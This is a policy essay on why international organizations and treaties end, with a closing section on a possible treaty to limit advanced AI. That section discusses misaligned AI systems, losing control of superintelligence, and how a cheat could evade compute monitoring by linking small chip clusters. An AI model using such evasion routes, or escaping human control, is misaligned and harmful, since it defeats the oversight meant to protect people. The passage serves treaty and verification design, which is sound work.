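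An organization can also survive while achieving very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organizations from 1950 onwards and classified about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. To count as alive, an organization had to meet at least once a year and make some progress towards its stated goals. Zombies met fairly regularly but fell well short of their goals. Some organizations are hard to classify. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic body, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

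Gray writes in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), that international organizations very rarely die outright. Much of the apparent conflict with the 39% figure comes from how one treats successors. European governments created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to share out American aid under the Marshall Plan. When the aid ran out, the organization kept meeting but produced less and less, and in 1961 its members turned it into the OECD, which compares and coordinates economic policy. One can count this as a death or a recovery, though anyone who wants to know whether governments kept cooperating would count it as a recovery.

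### What predicts each ending

States withdraw mainly to bargain. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that a country is more likely to leave an organization if its preferences have moved away from the other members' or if its power is declining, since it will have even less influence later. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and stayed. Populist and nationalist governments are not systematically more likely to withdraw, and neither are members of organizations with strong enforcement. Most exits are isolated, though a powerful state's departure can lead others to leave. Eight countries followed Britain out of the UN Industrial Development Organization between 2012 and 2017.

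In the seven years after a state unilaterally left a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer agreements that included that state, according to Schmidt, while countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. For an average treaty, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. This drop would probably make a government hesitate to leave over a minor grievance, but would probably not stop one that thinks its security is at stake.

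Outside shocks are a leading reason international organizations end, and the rate at which they ended peaked around the two world wars. Of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914, 16 were gone by 1929. Regional bodies in Europe, Africa and the Americas were six to seven times as likely to end as global ones. Organizations with many members lasted longer, though this may be partly because successful organizations attract members. Those with technical tasks, such as setting standards for telegraphs or weights and measures, were the least likely to end. When one did, another body usually took over its work. Security organizations tended to end during political upheavals, and nobody replaced them. This is a problem for existential-risk strategy, which needs security agreements to work when relations between great powers are at their worst.

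Whether an organization becomes a zombie has more to do with its staff. Gray found that organizations were more likely to stay active if their officials could make policy independently and if the job, including its location, attracted talented people.

Of the 218 international organizations that ended, only four did so because their term expired. Expiry was the rarest cause because governments rarely set an end date for an organization, though they often set one for an arms treaty.

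### The arithmetic of a thousand years

If an agreement has the same chance *r* of ending each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>n</sup>. The same formula gives humanity's chance of surviving *n* years if *r* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

| Yearly chance of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
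| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Real organizations have had yearly death rates near the top of this table. In the 1980s, a calm decade, about 5% of existing organizations died, or 0.5% per year. In the 1990s, 18% died, or 2% per year, and in the 1940s, 29% died, or 3.4% per year. A 90% chance of lasting a thousand years requires a yearly rate of about 0.01%, roughly one-fiftieth of the 1980s rate.

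Assuming a constant rate may be wrong, because older organizations die less often. Half of all deaths came within twenty years of founding, and the risk levelled off at around fifty years. But this doesn't prove that age makes an organization stronger. If half of all new organizations had a 3% yearly chance of ending and the other half had a 0.3% chance, the average rate would start at 1.65% and fall to about 0.85% after fifty years. It would fall because most of the higher-risk organizations had gone, even if none had become safer. The average could never fall below 0.3%, and at that rate an organization has a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years.

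As a rough check, of 24 intergovernmental organizations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015, which implies that about 0.6% stopped operating each year. This record covers two centuries at most. There are no data on how such organizations fare over a millennium, so a claim that a new one will last that long has to rest on something other than the historical record.

### Why successors may matter more than survival

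Humanity needs some adequate treaty to be in force nearly all of the time, but no particular treaty has to last a thousand years.

Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.2% per year without a treaty and 0.02% with one. Suppose also that a treaty lasts 30 years on average, which is fairly ordinary.

| What happens after the treaty ends | Humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|
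| Nothing replaces it | 14% |
| A new treaty follows after a gap of two years, every time | 73% |
| The treaty never ends | 82% |

A series of treaties that eventually end, with short gaps between them, achieves most of what a permanent one would. If the gaps were twenty years long, the chance would fall to about 40%, so how quickly governments replace a treaty matters a great deal.

The same point applies if one failure to agree on a successor ends the series for good. If each treaty has a 3% yearly chance of ending and governments replace it nine times out of ten, the series has a 0.3% yearly chance of ending. To bring that down to 0.01%, governments would have to replace treaties about 299 times out of 300. Making each treaty last longer also helps, because governments then have to agree on a successor less often.

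This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a successor may be weaker than the treaty it replaces, or that the end of a treaty may itself be dangerous because rivals start to build what it had banned. Succession is also least reliable for security organizations, where it would be most useful.

### The end of the US–Russian arms treaties

Washington and Moscow have brought six treaties limiting nuclear weapons or missile defences into force since 1972. All six have ended.

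| Treaty | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | Missile launchers | 1972–1977 | Expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against missiles | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew |
| START I | Long-range weapons | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| Moscow Treaty | Deployed warheads | 2003–2011 | New START replaced it |
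| New START | Long-range weapons | 2011–2026 | Expired |

The six treaties were in force for a combined total of about 104 years, so they ended at a rate of almost 6% per year. Six cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and four of these treaties had fixed terms. But the rate is far too high for a treaty to be likely to last a century.

The ABM Treaty had no end date. Helfer quotes its exit clause, which let either side leave if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice because it wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. It was then at the height of its power, so the finding that declining states are more likely to leave organizations does not explain this exit. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which had never taken effect.

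The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after a long dispute with Russia. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that the treaty didn't bind China, which had built many missiles of the same range.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It had a term of ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five, which the two governments used in 2021. By then the treaty was already losing its effect. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data, so neither could use the treaty to check on the other during its last three years. Russia said it would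 still stay within the limits.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments signed nothing, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump then called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Such promises can hold for a while. The superpowers mostly observed SALT II until 1986, though they never ratified it. But either side can drop a promise at any time, and without inspections or data exchanges both have to rely on satellites and spies, which can count missile silos much more easily than the warheads on each missile.

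For more than 53 years, until February 2026, at least one of these treaties was always in force, though none lasted much more than 31 years. No treaty in force limited long-range missiles between 1977 and 1994, but overlapping agreements kept both sides' inspectors and negotiators at work for decades. A successor to New START could still follow after a gap, but it may be harder to negotiate than earlier treaties because the United States wants China to take part and China, whose arsenal is much smaller, has refused.

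### The exits of 2025 and 2026

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel landmines. No country had left it before the summer of 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice within two months. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention, and all five said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made them less safe. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention. The convention has no provision for suspension, and a country at war that gives notice of withdrawal remains bound until the war is over. In March 2025, Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

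Five exits from about 165 members in one year is a rate of 3%, about fifteen times Helfer's average. Over the Mine Ban Convention's whole history, however, five exits in about 4,000 country-years of membership is 0.13% per year, slightly below that average. The exits were unusual because they came so close together. The earlier calculation with eight indispensable members assumed that each decides independently, but these five were reacting to the same threat. A treaty whose members share a danger may lose no members for decades and then lose several of the most important ones at once.

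The American exits differ because one country left many bodies at once. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered withdrawal from WHO and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and both withdrawals took effect in January 2026. A February 2025 order required a review of every intergovernmental organization to which the United States belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). The United States also gave notice that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2026. On 7 January 2026, Trump announced withdrawal from 66 more bodies.

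The figure of 66 exaggerates the change. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list, including the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other bodies outside the UN are forums, funds and programmes. At least two entries, the UN University and a coordinating board of UN chiefs, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up. The United States is staying in the UN itself, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes.

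No one has published a full count for 2025 and 2026 that matches the older data. A partial count would include WHO, UNESCO, four small organizations from the January list, and the departure of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger from the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025. If all of these take effect, there will have been nine exits in two years, which is at most slightly above the historical average of three to four per year. Exits also clustered in 1935–1940 and 1949–1952, when relations between great powers were breaking down as they are now. The United States has announced at least six departures in two years, which is very high for a single country, given that the average country has left about two organizations since 1914.

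The size of the departing member matters more here than the number of exits, because the United States had been WHO's largest funder. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the US absence may have helped the remaining members agree on the Pandemic Agreement. That is possible, but the agreement is still unfinished. The two researchers also found that an organization is more likely to die after losing founding members, though losing an economically powerful member can sometimes help it survive.

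The United States may well come back. It has left and rejoined UNESCO twice, and it left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined three months later. Rejoining the Paris Agreement could be harder next time, because the January list includes the 1992 UN climate convention, and only members of that convention can belong to the agreement. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president would need the Senate's approval again to rejoin it.

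## Which features make an agreement durable?

Negotiators can decide how long an agreement runs, how a member may leave and what it gives up by leaving, though they can't prevent the wars and elections that end treaties. Strict terms make an agreement harder to abandon, so members can rely on one another, but governments may refuse to sign them or may break them when conditions change.

### Why states write limited agreements

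The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that a time limit on an agreement works as insurance. States use time limits more often when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out and want to avoid risk, and less often when renegotiating would take a lot of resources.

A government may accept a short, renewable treaty when it would refuse a long one. If a treaty is worth 2 a year to a government for the first ten years, and after that has a 70% chance of still being worth 2 a year and a 30% chance of being worth −10, the expected value of a fifty-year commitment is 20 + 40 × (1.4 − 3) = −44, so the government refuses. The expected value of a ten-year treaty that it renews only if things go well is 20 + 40 × 1.4 = 76. A right to withdraw offers similar protection, but a state that withdraws on its own angers its partners, whereas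 when a treaty expires, all the parties negotiate again on a date they have known for years.

Koremenos tested her theory on 234 agreements drawn at random from the UN's treaty records. Over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had an end date (Koremenos 2016, *(Re)discovering the continent*). About half of security treaties have one too. Of the 234 agreements, 70% let members withdraw and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving (Koremenos 2016, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*). Only 13 had no end date, withdrawal clause or escape clause.

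The best example of a useful time limit in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave exporting countries quotas to hold up the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A time limit made the deal acceptable to both sides, and members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Cooperation continued even though Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

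The data show which terms states choose, but not whether agreements with those terms last longer or whether members comply with them better. Koremenos mostly infers these benefits from the fact that states choose the terms. States may also have other reasons for choosing a time limit. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the laws and institutions already in place when states negotiate significantly influence that choice.

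### The case against easy exit

One view is that every promise in an agreement is worth less when the parties can leave easily. A government is unlikely, for example, to destroy a stockpile in return for a promise that its rival can drop in three months.

The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that American agreements that the Senate approves as treaties stay in force longer than those that presidents make in other ways. He took this as a sign that treaties are more serious commitments. Koremenos objects that Nyarko ignored how long the parties meant each agreement to last. A three-year deal to sell surplus cotton hasn't failed when it expires after three years. A permanent treaty may also survive because it requires little of its parties. She thinks the coffee agreements changed what the United States did far more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination has.

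Koremenos compares an agreement that ends once it has solved its problem to a successful course of medical treatment. The comparison doesn't fit the coffee quotas well, because they collapsed in 1989 when members couldn't agree on new ones. It also fits dangerous technologies badly, because they stay dangerous for as long as people know how to make them. A time limit on an agreement about such technologies makes sense mainly when the alternative is no agreement at all.

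### The 1995 extension

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a time limit and later became permanent. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date, according to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*. Italy, West Germany and other American allies objected, fearing for their security and nuclear industries. An Italian delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst. As a compromise, a majority of members would decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

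By 1995 the allies had stopped objecting, partly because the United States had given them military help and protection. The opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, many of which thought the nuclear states had done too little to disarm. One alternative was to extend the treaty for a series of fixed periods, with a vote at the end of each. This would have kept pressure on the nuclear states, but each vote would have put the treaty at risk. Even if each vote had a 95% chance of success, a treaty with a vote every five years would have only a 36% chance of surviving twenty votes.

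Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in May 1995 without a vote. In return, the nuclear states accepted stronger reviews, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Critics of the permanent extension gave up their best source of leverage for promises that nobody could enforce. The Middle East resolution later contributed to the failure of the 2015 review conference, and 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017. Still, starting with a fixed term and making the treaty permanent after members had some experience of it probably attracted more states than insisting on permanence in 1968 would have.

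### Notice periods

Making the agreement permanent didn't remove members' right to leave with three months' notice. A notice period is useful if it gives the other members time to respond. Suppose a state would need twelve months after leaving to build a banned weapon, and its rivals would need eighteen months to prepare. Six months' notice closes the gap if inspections continue during that time. If the weapon takes only a week to make, as some pathogens might, the notice period has to be almost eighteen months, and a state determined to have the weapon would probably cheat rather than wait.

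North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. The negotiations that followed led to a freeze on its plutonium production that lasted until 2002. When North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

A notice period can also outlast the government that wants to leave. The Gambia gave a year's notice to the International Criminal Court (ICC) in November 2016, but its president then lost an election and his successor cancelled the notice. The United States did leave the International Labour Organization in 1977, when its two-year notice period ended, and returned in 1980. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, mistakenly cites that case as another success, in which the organization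 reformed within the notice period and kept its member.

These are individual cases. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) says little is known about how withdrawal clauses affect states' decisions to join in practice.

### Scheduled revision

Regular reviews help most when members can use them to change the rules. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten the cuts on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. The original treaty called for a 50% cut in CFCs. In 1990 members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

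The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences can't change its rules. Goodman argues that they should not focus on regional disputes, even though they can't ignore them. That might produce more agreed documents, but it would not give the conferences more power. Geo News reported that after the third conference in a row failed, experts told AFP the treaty would continue with less legitimacy. A review can therefore damage a treaty by publicizing disagreements that it can't settle.

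### What members would lose by leaving

A member has a reason to stay if the treaty gives it something it can't get elsewhere, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade measures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with peaceful nuclear technology, but this benefit became less exclusive in 2008, when the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with India, which had never joined and had tested nuclear weapons.

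Iran is now testing how much the remaining benefits matter. In March 2026, during a new war with the United States and Israel, Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the treaty. "The NPT has brought us no benefit," a parliamentary spokesman wrote, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. The bill also calls for nuclear cooperation with friendly countries, including BRICS members, which would replace part of what Iran gets from membership. Lawmakers submitted a bill to parliament's presiding board in September, and in November a senior member still described withdrawal as a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Iran had not yet decided to leave, so something still made leaving unattractive, perhaps the fear of another attack.

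### Standing inspectorates

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent organization with its own inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects military sites and chemical plants, and by July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. A permanent staff keeps working between diplomatic meetings and has professional reasons to maintain the agreement.

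Koremenos found that 63% of disarmament agreements involve an international organization in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. This shows that states value help with monitoring where cheating is dangerous. There is less evidence that inspectorates make agreements last longer. Gray found that organizations with independent, talented staff are more likely to stay active, which supports the idea, but her data are on economic organizations.

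An inspectorate can't make a determined government obey. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons. Members can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory at short notice, but in more than 25 years none did.

### Why it is cheaper to keep an institution than to rebuild it

Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that the economic institutions the United States built after the Second World War could outlast American dominance, because keeping an institution costs less than creating one. Suppose an agency costs 30 to create and 1 a year to run, and governments discount the future at 5% a year. Creating it is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed 2.5 a year, but once it exists, keeping it is worthwhile if they exceed 1. The benefits can therefore fall by more than half before governments have a reason to close it.

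When the first START treaty expired in December 2009, American inspectors lost access to Russian nuclear bases for over a year. Many experts described this to the *Washington Post* as losing "the holy grail". Negotiators still had experienced staff and tested procedures to build on, and they finished New START within about a year. With no inspections since 2020, much of that experience is disappearing, so the next treaty will probably take longer to negotiate.

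Keohane's argument is plausible, but it explains why governments keep an institution that has become less useful, not why they would keep one they had come to see as a danger to them. Keeping an institution takes little effort, which may also help explain Gray's zombie organizations.

### Domestic law and domestic interests

Helfer counts thirty-nine countries whose constitutions require the legislature to approve leaving at least some treaties. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the ICC without parliament's consent, and the government took back its notice. That year Britain's Supreme Court also required an act of Parliament before Britain could give notice to leave the European Union, but Parliament passed one within two months. Such rules restrain a government that acts alone, but they would not help in Iran, where members of parliament are leading the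 push to withdraw.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to make its bans part of their criminal law, so that police and courts enforce them too. But legislatures can add exceptions when they pass these laws. The 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to foreign laboratories.

Businesses can help defend a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and the American chemical industry warned that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports. It lobbied the Senate, which approved the convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. We can't tell how many votes the lobbying changed. Such allies will be harder to find for a ban on a profitable technology, because the firms with the most at stake will be the ones that have to give it up.

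### Deep agreements or broad ones?

An agreement that demands a lot usually attracts fewer members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed in 1998 that a small, committed group should write the rules and admit others later, much as the European Union grew from six members. Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that demanding terms and wide membership conflict only if every member must accept the same obligations. The Montreal Protocol, for example, gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply.

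Suppose a deep treaty removes 90% of the danger its members create, while a shallow one that everybody joins removes 50% of all the danger. The deep treaty removes more danger if non-members create less than 44% of the total.

For a technology that could cause extinction, even a small share of the danger left outside a treaty may be too much. If the total danger is 1% a year and one outsider creates 30% of it, a treaty that eliminates everyone else's share still leaves 0.3% a year, or about a 26% chance of catastrophe within a century. The outsider may also speed up once its rivals have stopped. The most important members are therefore the few states able to build the technology, but a treaty they all join is useless if it permits the activity that would cause the catastrophe. The most promising compromise is a treaty that is very strict about a few activities and leaves the rest alone.

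Members can also try to make it pointless to stay outside the agreement. Under *Article XV* of a draft treaty against artificial superintelligence, a state that withdraws would remain subject to "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is developing such a system. This might deter a small country, but threatening a nuclear power could start a war.

### When power, technology or governments change

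Renegotiation worked for coffee partly because losing market share didn't expose Brazil to attack, whereas limits on warships affected a country's security. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three battleships for every five American or British ones. A conference in 1930 gave Japan better terms for some smaller ships and equality in submarines, but Japan wanted full equality and in 1934 gave two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. The notice period gave the other parties a warning, but no clause could settle which navy should dominate the Pacific. Of the three threats, treaty design protects an agreement least against a shift in military power.

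Negotiators can do more to prepare an agreement for new technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented. Members can also update its lists of chemicals that need special controls, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which Russian agents had used in England the year before. The disadvantage of a ban based on purpose is that inspectors must judge a state's intentions, which is harder than counting canisters.

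*Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018), a theoretical study, finds that the prospect of new leaders can make an agreement between two governments either easier or harder to reach. This is because whatever the governments sign before an election becomes the starting point for later bargaining.

A long exit process may keep a country in an agreement until the next election, even if its current government wants to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement's waiting and notice periods delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. His administration, however, stopped carrying out the American pledge as soon as he made the announcement. For a treaty on a dangerous weapon, three years of membership without compliance might be worse than an open exit, because other members could keep restraining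 themselves and get nothing in return.

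## Could states agree to limit advanced AI, and would the agreement hold?

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system may be. Governments that wanted one would face the same questions as arms negotiators: who has to join, how to check compliance, and what to do when the technology changes. But they would have less time to answer them, because the leading systems improve from month to month.

### The main proposals

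Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible bodies:

| Body | What it would do | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about risks and benefits | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research to summarize, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | IAEA, International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards go out of date, and states may not join |
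| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, a partnership that supplies vaccines | The same systems can also do harm |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers large computing resources | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies may not share their models |

They also listed eight jobs that international bodies could do, and marked which would help manage rivalry between states. Only checking compliance and controlling inputs such as chips got an unqualified yes. Expert reports, safety standards and joint research got a no. The bodies that are easiest to create would therefore do the least to manage that rivalry.

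The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants states to stop developing advanced AI. It expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically everything, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Under MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs (the computation that produces a model) above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Members would also keep AI chips in monitored buildings and restrict research that makes training more efficient. A state that left the treaty could face "Protective Actions".

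In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence, which needs no formal agreement. They expect a state that sees a rival close to dominating through AI to sabotage the rival's project, by hacking if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. But this deterrence requires each state to know how far its rivals have got and to be able to stop them without starting a larger war.

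The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 called for paced development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, did the same in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The second would be harder for companies to take on their own, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

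### How safety efforts combine

Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the dangers of AI into misuse, misaligned systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and systemic harm that builds up as societies come to depend on AI. Countries' efforts combine differently for each danger.

A treaty to prevent misuse would have to cover every developer with a capable enough system, because someone who wants help making a pathogen will use whichever capable system refuses least. If nine developers build strong safeguards and a tenth doesn't, the nine will prevent little misuse.

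Misalignment is closer to the earlier example of ten pathogen laboratories. Each developer adds its own chance of losing control, so one country's precautions help even if others take none. But one developer's carelessness can lead others to take fewer precautions. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows for lowering its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without such safeguards. The rule keeps a cautious company from falling behind, but it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

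Much of the systemic harm, such as unemployment, falls on the country that adopts the technology, so its government has its own reasons to act and needs a treaty less.

Safety research depends on the best single effort, at least if the researchers publish. One reliable method of controlling advanced systems could protect everybody, so a few rich countries could set up the AI Safety Project without waiting for the rest. But a controllable system is also more useful, so companies and armies may deploy it sooner.

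### What inspectors could check

AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons in one respect. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, and the data centres that hold them are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. Satellites and sales records can show roughly where most of the chips are.

MIRI's draft relies on this. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training uses perhaps 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would need

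10<sup>24</sup> / (16 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned level. A cheat could, however, link a hundred such clusters and finish in 18 days if the connections between them were as fast as those inside a data centre. Real connections would be much slower, but even at a tenth of the speed the run would take only six months. Inspectors would therefore have to trace chips from the factory as well as look for large buildings, and they would have trouble finding chips that changed hands before anyone kept a register.

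Nobody can easily tell from outside what a data centre's chips are doing. The same building can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors who examined the work itself might see customers' data, military projects and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. This makes the inspection dilemma acute, because anyone who copies the weights has the whole model, whereas a Soviet inspector who looked at an American missile couldn't take it home.

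In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a partial solution in which chips would occasionally store a coded fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for them. Like the X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory, the scheme would let inspectors check one thing while revealing little else. But both sides would have to trust the chips, and China might not trust chips designed by an American company.

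Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring would be "highly difficult" across major geopolitical divides. They saw some prospect of monitoring in smaller rivalries, and allowed that the great powers might share an interest in safe systems. But the leading developers are American and Chinese, so the main problem is monitoring across a major divide.

### How many governments have to agree?

For now, a treaty between the United States and China could cover most of the danger, and two countries are in a much better position to cooperate than the hundred in Barrett's model. A few other governments matter because their companies help make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

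Members of a treaty could use such restrictions to make staying outside expensive, as members of the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with non-members. But the suppliers don't always agree. In November 2026 the Dutch foreign minister opposed an American bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment for China, according to Elbalad News' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

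Restricting chip sales now also makes access to chips a weaker inducement later. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thought the firms were probably many years behind. If he is right, access to chips will remain a strong inducement for some time, but not permanently.

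More governments will matter to an agreement if advanced AI keeps getting cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years and $100,000 in six. A two-country treaty might then cover only a small part of the danger.

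Developers spread the technology even faster when they publish their models' weights, because anyone can copy them and no treaty can recall the copies. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping has promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". His argument is serious and may win China support, but open weights would make later limits much harder to enforce. Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative would share access without necessarily giving away the weights, so it could give poorer countries a reason to accept limits.

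### Can the limits keep up?

A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve, because developers can do more with the same number of operations. Members could lower the limit regularly, but inspectors would then have to cover more sites, including smaller ones, and members could dispute each change. The research restrictions MIRI proposes would slow that improvement, but enforcing them would require governments to monitor what scientists work on and publish, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

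Better methods also leave inspectors less time to catch cheating. If inspectors have a 5% chance each month of discovering a secret project, they have a 71% chance of finding a two-year project before it finishes, but only a 26% chance of finding a six-month one in time.

Deterrence has a similar weakness, because a government can threaten the right data centre only if it knows which one matters, and a software breakthrough might give no visible sign. The government could strike too late, or strike a harmless project out of nervousness. Deterrence also does more to stop one country from dominating than to keep AI under control. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

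Amodei's evaluators would cope better with technical change, because they could test what a system does instead of counting operations. But they would depend on the company to give them access, and China would learn little from a good report on an American model unless it trusted the evaluators.

### What governments have done so far

Some binding rules on AI exist, but none of them is an agreement between rivals to limit it:

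| Measure | Who takes part | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN member states | No | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | No | Nobody |
| US–China understanding on military AI | United States and China | No, and not in writing | Nobody |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | US government and six companies | No | Outside auditors |
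| Chip export controls | United States, Japan and the Netherlands | Yes, under national law | National authorities |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply AI in the European Union | Yes | European and national authorities |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Like the commission Ho and colleagues proposed, the 40-member panel assesses research but can't inspect or forbid anything. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. It had scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

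China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China risks little by supporting UN rules that the United States is likely to block, so its position is weak evidence that it would accept strict limits on itself.

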